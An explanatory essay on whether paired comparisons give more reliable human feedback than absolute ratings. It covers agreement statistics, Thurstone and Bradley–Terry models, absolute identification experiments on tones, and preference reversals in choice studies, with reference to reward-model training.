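# Asking people to compare instead of rate: how reliable relative feedback is and how preference learning uses it

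## Relative questions, absolute ratings and what "reliable" means

An absolute question asks someone to score one item on its own, for example by giving a film stars, an essay a mark or a song a thumbs-up. A relative question, or comparison, asks them to put two or more items in order, usually by picking the better of two. Comparisons have a long history in psychology, and *Paired Comparisons*, by the statistician Bradley, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the fields where they caught on most. More recently, AI companies have made them a standard part of training. Annotators choose between two chatbot answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns from those choices to score new answers. Some recommender systems (software that suggests films, songs or products) also ask users to compare items. The usual justification is that people answer relative questions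 more reliably than absolute ones.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes a case in which rating and comparing led to opposite results. A language model had produced two answers to the question "What is Age of Empires", each drawing on a long passage about that series of video games. Three annotators who saw only the first answer scored it 4, 6 and 5 out of 7, an average of 5. Three who saw only the second scored it 2, 6 and 4, an average of 4. But three other people who saw both answers side by side all preferred the second. The written reasons on both sides make sense. The person who gave the 2 complained that the answer merely copied the passage and then broke off, while the people who compared the answers liked how much detail it contained. With only three people per task, and different people in each, some of this reversal could be luck or taste. Still,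 which result to trust depends on what "reliable" means.

### The formats and what each one yields

In the simplest relative question, a person sees two items and must pick the better one. Some designers add a tie option. Others ask how much better the winner is, which gives a graded preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), for example, used a six-step scale that ran from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no neutral step. With more than two items, a person can pick the best, pick the best and the worst, or rank the whole set. The absolute formats are likes, star ratings, sliders and rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, that a grader applies to one output.

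| Format | Possible answers | What one answer settles about order |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, no ties | 2 | the one pair |
| Pair with a tie option | 3 | the one pair, unless the person calls a tie |
| Graded preference, six steps | 6 | the one pair, plus a rough size for the gap |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 of 6 pairs |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 5 of 6 pairs |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | all 6 pairs |
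| Like or no like | 2 | nothing, until a second item has an answer too |
| Five stars | 5 | the same |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | 101 | the same |
| Rubric, ten criteria at one point each | 11 totals | the same |

Picking the best and the worst of four items settles five of the six pairs. If A is the best and D the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, which leaves only B against C undecided. Jordan Louviere devised this format, called best–worst scaling, in 1987, and survey researchers use it largely to get around people's habits with rating scales. The two picks settle 2k − 3 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k items, so the share settled falls as the list grows, from 7 of 10 pairs for five items to 17 of 45 for ten.

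The last column is a little unfair to ratings, because twenty star ratings place twenty items on one scale and can order up to 190 pairs, which would otherwise take 190 separate questions. The number is lower when items tie, since two items with the same number of stars have no order. The annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues first rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale and then compared the two. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one answer, which the five-point scale had been too coarse to register.

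A comparison doesn't show how good either item is, so even two useless answers produce a winner. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which studies how to find the top few items on a small budget, says that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while the value of a comparison depends heavily on which items are compared. It adds that once the contenders are known, comparisons can be far better at ordering them.

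Many designers add extra answer options to recover some of the absolute information that a comparison leaves out. Raters of synthetic speech in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of Indian languages, could answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad" instead of naming a winner. These answers are coarse absolute ratings, and they bring back some of the trouble with such ratings because each person has to decide where a tie begins. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator never called a tie and another did so on 25.7% of pairs. The annotators who gave scores varied more, with extreme scores making up 10% of one person's answers and 81% of another's. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with native speakers of three languages and found that they disagreed mostly about what counted as a tie. When neither side called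 a tie, they named the same winner 88 to 93% of the time.

Wang and colleagues left out the tie button to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Annotators then have to look more closely at small differences. But those who see no difference also have to choose, and their random choices can't be told apart from other votes in the data.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

Someone who calls comparisons more reliable may mean that people give the same answer when asked the same question again later, which psychologists call intra-rater reliability. They may instead mean that different people give the same answer, which is called inter-rater reliability. Most annotation projects report inter-rater reliability because it doesn't require a second session.

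"Reliable" can also mean that a person's answers are consistent with one another. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. Three forced choices among three items can come out in eight ways. Two of these are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so a person who clicks at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Star ratings can't produce a cycle because numbers are always in order, so the absence of cycles doesn't show that the rater was consistent.

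Finally, "reliable" can mean that the answers are correct. Checking this requires a known truth, such as the weights of two cylinders or Manchester United's record goalscorer, a question in Bansal and colleagues' data. For a poem or a song there may be no such truth, so researchers use agreement instead. Validity is the broader term for whether answers track the quality they are supposed to measure.

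Raw percent agreement makes a format look more reliable than it is when annotators can easily agree by chance. Two annotators who each choose the left-hand answer half the time, without reading anything, will match on 50% of pairs on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and full agreement to 1, so in this example a 75% match gives a kappa of 0.5.

A common measure of agreement for scores is Krippendorff's alpha, which *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another gives the same essays 3, 4 and 5. The two scores for each essay differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 4 using squared differences, the usual choice for numerical scores. The average squared difference between two scores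 drawn at random from all six is also 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4 = 0, which means the raters agree no more than chance would predict.

Yet the two raters put the essays in the same order. Kendall's tau measures this kind of agreement. It is the number of pairs of items that both people order the same way, minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. For the three essays, tau is 1, the highest possible value. If one judge ranks four items A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

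The gap between these two measures is a large part of the case for comparisons. When one person's 7 is another's 5, a problem known as miscalibration, their scores disagree even if they would rank the items in the same order. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use scores. But raters can also disagree about which items are better. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators scored the output of eight systems, with average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their alpha was 0.014, essentially zero. Correlation ignores differences in level, but it was still only 0.17 or 0.18 for each pair of annotators. They used the scale differently and also mostly disagreed about what was good, so switching to comparisons would have fixed only the first problem.

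Agreement also depends on which pairs people see. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), both authors labelled the same 204 comparisons, judging which of two answers a described student would prefer. They agreed on 55% of the comparisons that were hardest for an AI judge, barely above chance, and on 82% of the clearest ones. So a project can raise its agreement figure by pairing good answers with terrible ones.

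Another way to raise measured agreement is to delete the disagreements. The raw graded preferences of Wang and colleagues had a kappa of 0.489, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They then kept the three most similar judgments on each task and dropped the tasks where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping the tasks whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for a larger successor dataset, filtered in a similar way. This filtering is a sensible way to clean training data, but the unfiltered 0.489 is the better evidence of how well people agree when they compare.

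Even genuine agreement does not establish validity. Two annotators who always choose the longer answer will agree perfectly with each other and with themselves, and their choices will be transitive, but they will be measuring length. Testing validity requires comparing their choices with an outside reference. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports this comparison separately from agreement between annotators. Eight people judged which of two captions better fitted its image. Pairs of annotators agreed on 95% of these judgments on average, and the majority choice matched the reference order every time. This is still a weak test, because many of the captions compared were far apart and the reference order itself came from ratings.

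### Thurstone's model: a score plus noise

A single comparison shows which item a person prefers but doesn't give either item a score. Turning many comparisons into scores requires an assumption about why people's answers vary. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone started from the observation that people who compare the same two handwriting samples on different occasions sometimes contradict themselves. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a typical value.

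In modern terms, each item has a latent score, a quality that nobody observes directly, and on each occasion the person perceives that score plus a random error. Write a and b for the latent scores of items A and B. The person picks A when

a + error on A > b + error on B,

which is the same as saying that the difference between the errors (B's minus A's) is smaller than the gap a − b. The win rate therefore depends on the gap and on how the errors are distributed, and on nothing else.

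Thurstone took the errors to follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. In the simplest version, Case V, every item has errors of the same spread, σ, and the errors on the two items are independent. The difference between two such errors is again normal, with spread √2 × σ. So the chance that A wins is the share of a normal curve that lies below (a − b)/(√2 × σ). Read backwards, with σ as the unit of measurement, this turns an observed win rate into a distance:

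a − b = 1.4142 × x,

where x is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed win rate below it. If A wins 75% of the time, x is 0.674 and the items lie 0.95 units apart.

Case V is the last of Thurstone's five cases, and he recommended it only for rather coarse work. It assumes that the errors in judging the two samples are independent. But Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood will see both samples as a little better than usual, so the two errors move together and largely cancel in the comparison. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the spread of the difference falls from 1.41σ to σ, and a gap of one unit gives a win rate of 84% instead of 76%. The errors in two star ratings from different days would not cancel in this way. This is probably the clearest theoretical reason to expect comparisons to be more reliable. Thurstone also described an opposite effect,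 where an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse and so push the errors in opposite directions. For complicated things like handwriting, he guessed that the correlation was low and set it to zero.

The law originally described one person who judges each pair many times. Thurstone extended it to a group in which each member judges each pair once, and used that version in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. He wrote that this extension is safe as long as the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features. A 50% win rate can mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the group firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B. The model gives A and B the same score in both cases.

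### The Bradley–Terry model, with a worked example

The model that most AI work uses differs only in the shape of the noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, collect more than a dozen ways to arrive at it, and one of them needs almost no mathematics. Imagine two football teams that score at random moments, A at an average rate of p goals an hour and B at a rate of q. The first goal wins. The chance that A scores first is

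p / (p + q).

That is the Bradley–Terry model. To see that it is also a "score plus noise" model, let A's latent score a be the logarithm of p, and do the same for B. Being first to score is then equivalent to having the larger value of "latent score plus error", where the error follows a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. In terms of latent scores the formula becomes

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

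the logistic function of the gap. There is a psychological story for each kind of noise as well. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, the errors come out normal and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the strongest of them, the errors can come out Gumbel and Bradley–Terry follows. Nobody needs to settle which story is true, because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

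With a gap of 1.1, the odds that A beats B are e^1.1, almost exactly three to one, so A wins about 75% of the time. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at three to one and B beats C at three to one, A should beat C at nine to one, or 90% of the time. (Thurstone's model predicts 91% from the same two 75% steps.) Ernst Zermelo worked out the model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chess still uses a close relative, the Elo system, in which a gap of 1.1 corresponds to about 191 points.

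Real tables of wins never fit perfectly. Suppose that people compare three answers, 20 times per pair, with these results:

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| B | 5 | – | 15 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 5 | – | 9 |

A beats B at three to one, and B beats C at three to one, so A should have beaten C in 18 of 20 comparisons, but it won 16. No set of scores reproduces all three results, so the standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the whole table most probable. For this model, those are the scores that make every item's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

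The table is symmetrical around B, so we can set B's score to 0 and give A and C opposite scores. If A's score is 1 and C's is −1, A should win 73.1% of its comparisons with B and 88.1% of those with C, or 32.2 out of 40. The table shows only 31 wins, so the scores must be closer together. With scores of 0.86 for A, 0 for B and −0.86 for C, A's win rates are 70.2% and 84.8%, which gives the expected 14 + 17 = 31 wins. These are the fitted scores. If C had lost all 40 of its comparisons, fitting would break down because no finite score for C would be low enough.

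Adding 5 to every score gives 5.86, 5 and 4.14. The gaps stay the same, so the predicted win rates do too, and the scores fit the table equally well. Adding or subtracting any other number would have the same result. Comparisons can show that A is better than B, and by how much relative to the noise, but not whether the three answers are all excellent or all terrible. Thurstone made the same point when he called the origin of his scale arbitrary. A project that needs to know how good the answers are must use other data, such as a few absolute ratings.

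The fitted scores also imply that a person with transitive preferences will sometimes choose in a cycle. Suppose one person compares each of the three pairs once, and their latent scores for A, B and C are 0.86, 0 and −0.86. The chance of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A is 0.702 × 0.702 × 0.152, about 7.5%, and the cycle in the other direction has the same chance. So this person will produce a cycle about 15% of the time. A few cycles in a dataset can therefore come from noise alone. The model cannot account for a cycle that consistently runs in the same direction, as might happen if people judged A against B on accuracy and B against C on style.

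### More than two items at once

The football picture extends to any number of teams. If they all play at once and are ranked by the order in which they score their first goals, the chance that a given team comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The same rule applies to second place among the remaining teams, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which with two items is the same as Bradley–Terry. For the three answers above, the rates are e^0.86, e^0 and e^−0.86, or about 2.36, 1 and 0.42. A has a 2.36/3.78, or 62%, chance of coming first. B then has a 70% chance of beating C. The full ranking A, B, C therefore has a chance of about 44%, against 17% if all six orders were equally likely. A full ranking uses every step of this procedure, while a best-of-four question uses only the first.

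The model relies on the assumption, which the psychologist Duncan Luce stated as an axiom in 1959, that the odds between A and B do not depend on what else is on the list. This is often reasonable, but it fails for near-copies. Suppose that A and B are equally good, so each wins half the time, and a third answer is added that is A with one comma moved. The model now gives each answer a third of the first places, so B's share drops from one half to one third. But a reader who cannot tell the two versions of A apart would still choose B half the time.

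## Perception experiments: how finely people can judge one thing at a time

Psychologists have measured the gap between absolute and relative judgment most precisely with simple things such as tones, lines and salty water. The experimenter knows the exact pitch, length or saltiness of each one, so can mark every answer right or wrong. The usual test of absolute judgment is called absolute identification. The experimenter chooses a set of items that differ in only one respect, for example ten tones of different pitch, and numbers them from lowest to highest. The experimenter then plays the tones one at a time in random order, and the listener types the number they think each one has. In most versions, the correct number appears on the screen before the next tone.

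Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed the early experiments, including one in which the psychologist Irwin Pollack used up to 14 tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three, and seldom did when there were four. They often made mistakes with five or more, and made a great many with 14.

### Miller's limit

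Miller measured results for tones, tastes and lines in bits so that he could compare them. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, so two bits decide among four and three bits among eight. In a tone experiment, the number of bits transmitted measures how far a listener's answer narrows down which tone played. If there are eight equally likely tones, identifying the one that played takes 3 bits. If each answer narrows the eight down to two equally likely tones, 1 more bit is needed to identify the tone, so the answer has transmitted 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

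In Pollack's experiment the transmitted information rose with the number of tones to about 2 bits and then levelled off near 2.5. Turning bits back into possibilities gives

2^2.5 ≈ 5.7,

so listeners did about as well as if they could sort the tones into six classes without error and knew nothing more. Pollack also changed the range of pitches by a factor of about 20, and the result hardly moved. Nor could listeners add two sets together. Someone who can name five high tones in one series and five low ones in another will still make mistakes when all ten come mixed.

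Other senses gave similar figures. People could distinguish about five levels of loudness (2.3 bits) and about four of saltiness (1.9 bits). The lowest figure in Miller's review was 1.6 bits, for the curvature of a line, and the highest was 3.9 bits, or about 15 positions, for a pointer between two marks. People with absolute pitch are an exception. They can name 50 or 60 tones, and Miller admitted he could not explain how.

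### Telling two things apart

People judge far better when they compare. The smallest difference they can reliably detect is called the just noticeable difference, which psychologists often define as the difference at which people correctly pick the greater of two items 75% of the time. The 19th-century physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that it is roughly a fixed proportion of the size of what is being judged, a relationship now called Weber's law. For example, if a person can only just tell 102 grams from 100, they will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200.

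Untrained listeners can tell apart tones that differ in pitch by roughly 1%, and musicians do better. Going from 100 to 8,000 hertz in steps of 1% takes about 440 steps, whereas listeners could name only six classes of pitch. This contrast is a little unfair because Miller's six classes are free of error, while people get a 1% difference wrong a quarter of the time. But under Thurstone's model, tripling the difference raises the share of correct choices from 75% to about 98%, and steps of that size would still leave nearly 150 tones. According to *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification*, people can name perhaps a handful of levels of intensities such as brightness and loudness, but may be able to tell hundreds apart by comparing.

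The clearest evidence comes from testing both abilities in the same people with the same tones. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) asked 120 students to identify tones by number from sets of six, eight or ten. Neighbouring tones differed by 6% for some students and by 12% for others. Only 1.2% of answers fell on the wrong side of the previous tone's number, so the students almost always knew whether a tone was higher or lower than the one before. But their answers transmitted only 1.26 to 1.52 bits, equivalent to sorting the tones without error into fewer than three classes and well below Pollack's figure.

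A comparison can transmit at most one bit, so naming a tone gave the experimenter slightly more information per answer. The advantage of comparing is that people can detect smaller differences.

### What a theory has to explain

Moving the tones further apart helps when neighbouring tones are so close that people can barely distinguish them, but beyond that point it makes little difference. For the students with ten tones, doubling the spacing from 6% to 12% only raised the transmitted information from 1.26 to 1.41 bits. Stewart and colleagues ran a second experiment with the tones 25% apart, and the figure was again 1.41. This suggests that poor hearing doesn't cause the limit, because if it did, wider spacing would remove it.

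Adding other items to the set can even make two items harder to name. In a 1986 experiment that Stewart and colleagues reanalysed, Lockhead and Hinson used three tones of different loudness. Listeners confused the tones at 60 and 62 decibels more often when the third tone was at 54 decibels than when it was closer, at 58.

People also name the lowest and highest items best and do worse towards the middle, a pattern called the bow effect. This is partly because there are fewer ways to be wrong at the ends, since nobody can guess too low for tone 1. But most wrong answers are only one or two places off, so having fewer possible wrong answers explains the high accuracy at the ends better than the gradual decline towards the middle.

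Finally, each answer depends on what came before. People answer as if the current item were closer to the previous one than it is, which psychologists call assimilation. They also push their answers slightly away from items further back, an effect known as contrast. When a tone in the ten-tone sets came twice in a row, the students named the repeat correctly more than 98% of the time. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment that had looked for strong sequence effects and failed to find them.

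### The relative judgment model

Stewart and colleagues explain all this by proposing that people have no stable internal scale for pitch or loudness, or at least do not use one. The listener remembers the previous tone and its correct number, hears how far the new tone is above or below it, and works out an answer from that:

answer = previous correct number + (perceived gap ÷ size of one step) + noise.

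The model also assumes that traces of earlier gaps mix with the current one. Suppose tones 9, 3 and 5 play in that order. The gap between the last two is +2, and the gap before that was −6. About a tenth of the old gap carrying over best fitted the students' answers. At exactly a tenth, the listener perceives a gap of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and judges the last tone to be 3 + 1.4 = 4.4 instead of 5. This error is towards the 3 (assimilation) and away from the 9 (contrast), so the same assumption produces both effects.

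The noise in the model arises when the listener turns the gap into a number. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one is higher, six answers remain possible, from 5 to 10, but if the last tone was number 6, only four remain. The model scales a fixed amount of noise by the number of answers left, so more options mean larger errors. Tones in the middle leave more options open on average, which produces the bow. Because the noise does not come from hearing, moving the tones apart does not reduce it. To account for tones that are very close together, Stewart and colleagues had to add some noise in hearing as well.

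Stewart and colleagues tested the model by occasionally giving people false feedback. In the second experiment, 19 students identified ten tones by number, and on 5% of trials the screen showed a number that was off by one. If tone 3 plays and the screen shows 4, a student who judges the next tone to be two steps higher should call it 6 instead of 5. On average, the students' answers shifted by 0.57 of a step in the direction of the false feedback. The simplest form of the model predicts a full step. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the shift was smaller because the students also made some use of the tone before last.

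Some students had already mistaken tone 3 for number 4 when the false number appeared, and their next answers still shifted in the same way. The false number matched their answer, so it gave them no reason to revise their scale. The shift therefore can't be explained only by listeners with a stable scale concluding from a false correction that all their numbers had been too low.

Another experiment, by Stewart and Chater, used eight loudness levels and played each as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the sound switched from one kind to the other, the previous sound had less influence on people's answers. People also became less accurate, which suggests that they had been relying on the previous sound. If it had only distorted their judgment, they should have become more accurate after a switch.

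### Accounts that keep a long-term memory

Other psychologists think people do store lasting information about the items. In exemplar models, the listener remembers each item with its number, and answers with the number of the remembered item that best matches the new one. Items at the ends of the range have fewer similar neighbours, so people confuse them less. These models have not explained sequence effects well.

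*An Integrated Model of Choices and Response Times in Absolute Identification* (Brown, Marley and colleagues, 2008) presents a more successful rival, SAMBA, which combines shorter-term and longer-term memory. In SAMBA, people remember the two ends of the range and judge where a new item falls between them. It predicts both what people answer and how long they take, while the relative judgment model doesn't predict response times. SAMBA can also reproduce the false feedback results if we assume that feedback helps people keep the two ends in memory. But it can explain why people do so well when an item repeats only if the previous item replaces one of the ends on some trials, so SAMBA contains some relative judgment too.

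Much of the argument since 2005 has been about cases that the relative judgment model handles badly. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, argued that people become more accurate after a large jump between items, and that the model could match this only by mispredicting other results. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimates the size of the effect.

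Uneven spacing is a harder problem. If tones 1, 2 and 3 are at 54, 60 and 62 decibels, the first gap is 6 decibels and the second is 2, so a listener can't convert gaps into numbers at a single rate and has to know how the set is laid out. *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* (Stewart and Matthews, 2009) argues that a listener can learn the layout from gaps alone. Someone who hears that tone 2 is much louder than tone 1, and tone 3 only a little louder than tone 2, knows roughly how the three are spaced. A version of the model that included this knowledge fitted the data from an uneven set almost as well as SAMBA did. Whether to call such knowledge relative is partly a matter of definition, since it can be learned from gaps but is still a lasting memory of how the set is arranged.

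*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) tested the central step of the model directly. People saw one of eight lines at a time and reported how many places above or below the previous line it ranked in the set. They did this poorly. When a line was repeated, they correctly reported no change only 35% of the time, whereas people in the ordinary naming task named 65% of repeated lines correctly. It is hard to see how people this bad at judging gaps could be using them to name the lines.

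Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, doubts that the two tasks are comparable and proposes a looser kind of relative judgment, in which people notice whether an item is greater than, less than or about the same as the previous one. They have only a vague sense of the size of the gap, and it gets vaguer as the gap grows. This would explain why they cannot report the gap's size.

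There is also direct evidence that some absolute memory lasts. In experiments that Stewart and colleagues themselves describe, researchers changed the loudness of a whole set of tones from one day to the next, and people's answers leaned towards the previous day's numbering. Guest and colleagues judged that the evidence as a whole was slightly against purely relative judgment. That seems fair, but the dispute matters less for designing a rating scale than two points of agreement. Neither side has found that ordinary people can reliably name more than a few levels of a single quality, and both the relative judgment model and SAMBA must include the effect of the previous item to explain people's answers.

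### From tones to stars and sliders

These experiments used tones and lines instead of films or essays, so applying their results to ratings requires an inference. The limit on usable levels probably carries over in part. Five stars can convey at most 2.3 bits and a seven-point scale 2.8, which roughly matches what Pollack's listeners conveyed when judging pitch, so finer scales may add little. In one experiment in Miller's review, people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. In one version they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in another only with the positions that occurred. Their answers conveyed about 3.25 bits in both versions, enough to distinguish nine or ten positions. A slider with 101 settings may therefore record much more detail than the person's judgment contains.

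Drift and anchoring on recent items may be worse for ratings than for tones, because nobody tells a rater the correct number of stars. Laming had four people judge ten levels of loudness, for 3,000 trials without feedback and 3,000 with it. Without feedback, when the same loudness came twice in a row, the two answers correlated at 0.52 to 0.74, so someone who overestimated it the first time tended to overestimate it again. Feedback made this correlation much weaker. This suggests that people without feedback judge each tone relative to their last answer and carry over any mistake in it.

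Such mistakes can last. In an earlier experiment by Laming, 24 people matched each line they saw to one of five keys according to its length. Some of them temporarily moved one or more lengths to a neighbouring key, occasionally for as many as 50 responses. Laming expects the same drift in exam marking and medical screening. Giving each rater the items in a different random order would stop the drift from always favouring the same items, but it would still affect each person's scores.

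The limit of about six levels is less likely to apply to essays, because essays differ in many ways at once. Miller found that people can identify far more items when they vary in more than one way. People could identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square, compared with about ten along a line. In another experiment, listeners separately judged six properties of a tone, including pitch, loudness and duration, which resembles marking with a rubric. Together their answers transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 classes, but only 1.2 bits per judgment.

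Even when people give a single overall score, they may judge more finely if the things they are judging differ in several qualities. When the size, brightness and hue of an object all changed together, people's judgments conveyed 4.1 bits of information, against about 2.7 when only one of them changed. Good essays are often better than bad ones in several respects, so readers may be able to grade essays more finely than listeners can grade tones. Readers can also remember a particular essay much better than listeners can remember a particular pitch, which gives them lasting examples to judge against.

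The advantage of comparing may shrink when the items differ in more than one quality. A listener comparing two tones that differ only in pitch doesn't have to weigh one quality against another. But if one essay has the better argument and the other has the better style, the reader has to decide how much each quality counts, and may decide differently the next time.

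## Choice experiments: how comparing two options changes the answer

How much each quality counts can also depend on how the question is asked. Someone may choose one option over another, then put a higher value on the rejected one when asked about each separately. Psychologists have produced such reversals with bets, second-hand books and job candidates. Such options rarely have a correct order, so researchers can more easily show that two questions lead to different answers than show which answer to trust.

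### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly the same average payout. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket.

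The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the riskier one. They rarely chose the riskier bet and asked a higher price for the safer one. Two further experiments varied the kind of price and the stakes, and in the last one the students played the bets on a roulette wheel.

| Experiment | People | Price | Stakes | Chose the safer bet: priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet: priced the safer one higher |
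|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | lowest selling price | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | highest buying price | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | lowest selling price | real | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which people have the same true preferences in both tasks but sometimes slip when they choose or set a price. To produce the results of the first experiment, the shares of true preferences for the safer bet and for the riskier one would have to multiply to 0.295, but two shares that add up to 1 can't multiply to more than 0.25. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and they rated the choices they later reversed as high as the rest.

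Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who have to name a price start from the prize, because it is already an amount of money, and then reduce it to allow for the odds. For the riskier bets, they didn't reduce it nearly enough. In the first experiment, the average selling price of a riskier bet was $3.56 above its average payout, while that of a safer bet was 7 cents below. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the second experiment, a bigger prize on the riskier bet made people price it higher but had no effect on which bet they chose. The possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose but had no effect on which one they priced higher.

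Psychologists now call this the compatibility principle, which says that an attribute counts for more when it matches the kind of answer people have to give. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes it as the standard explanation for these reversals.

The bets show a gap between choosing and pricing, which may not extend to ratings such as stars or points. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that when people rated how attractive a bet was, they went mainly by the probabilities, just as they did when choosing. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson that gives better evidence on ratings. Everyone saw several products side by side. Some people chose one, and others rated how likely they would be to buy each. The choosers favoured a $139 Goldstar microwave and the raters a $179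 Panasonic. People may have given more weight to price when choosing, because prices are easy to compare across products, and more weight to brand when rating, because a good brand name means something on its own.

Choosing also biases people towards the attribute they consider most important. In an experiment by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, people considered two applicants for an engineering job. One scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people chose the applicant with the better technical score. Others saw the same applicants with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Their numbers implied that they would have preferred the applicant with the better human relations score.

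After the roulette experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to resolve their reversals. One student had picked the safer of two bets three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. Someone who acted on those answers could buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one and sell that for 400, losing 150 points without playing either bet. Six of the 11 students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how they could lose points in this way. The other two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

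### Seeing options together or alone

One of the students said that his view of the riskier bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". His explanation was plausible, because the students saw the bets in pairs when they chose and singly when they set prices. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, separated the effect of seeing bets singly or in pairs from the effect of choosing or pricing. When people saw the bets one at a time, they favoured the riskier ones whether they were choosing or pricing.

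In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) always asked for a price and varied only whether people saw one option or both. The 116 students imagined looking for a music dictionary in a second-hand bookshop. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more, about $24 compared with $20 for the torn one. That difference could have been due to chance, but the change in preference between seeing one dictionary and seeing both was too large for chance to explain.

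Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mostly by the condition of its cover. People who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries, so they give the number of entries more weight.

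Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar test. Different students saw different scores. Students given no other information rated an applicant with 1,100 points 5.1 on average and one with 1,400 points 5.8, a difference that could have been due to chance. Students who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 gave averages of 3.0 and 8.3. Both groups used the same rating scale, so ratings that are close together may mean that the raters don't know what range to expect.

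If Hsee is right, such information should also remove the reversal between seeing options together and seeing them alone. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All 202 students learned that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These are the average prices they offered:

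| | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together, range unknown | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone, range unknown | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, range known | $222 | $186 |
| Seen alone, range known | $222 | $177 |

Knowing the range brought the separate prices into line with the joint ones. This is the best evidence for Hsee's explanation, because the players and the kind of answer stayed the same. It also suggests that a rating can capture some of what a comparison captures if the rater has a good reference point.

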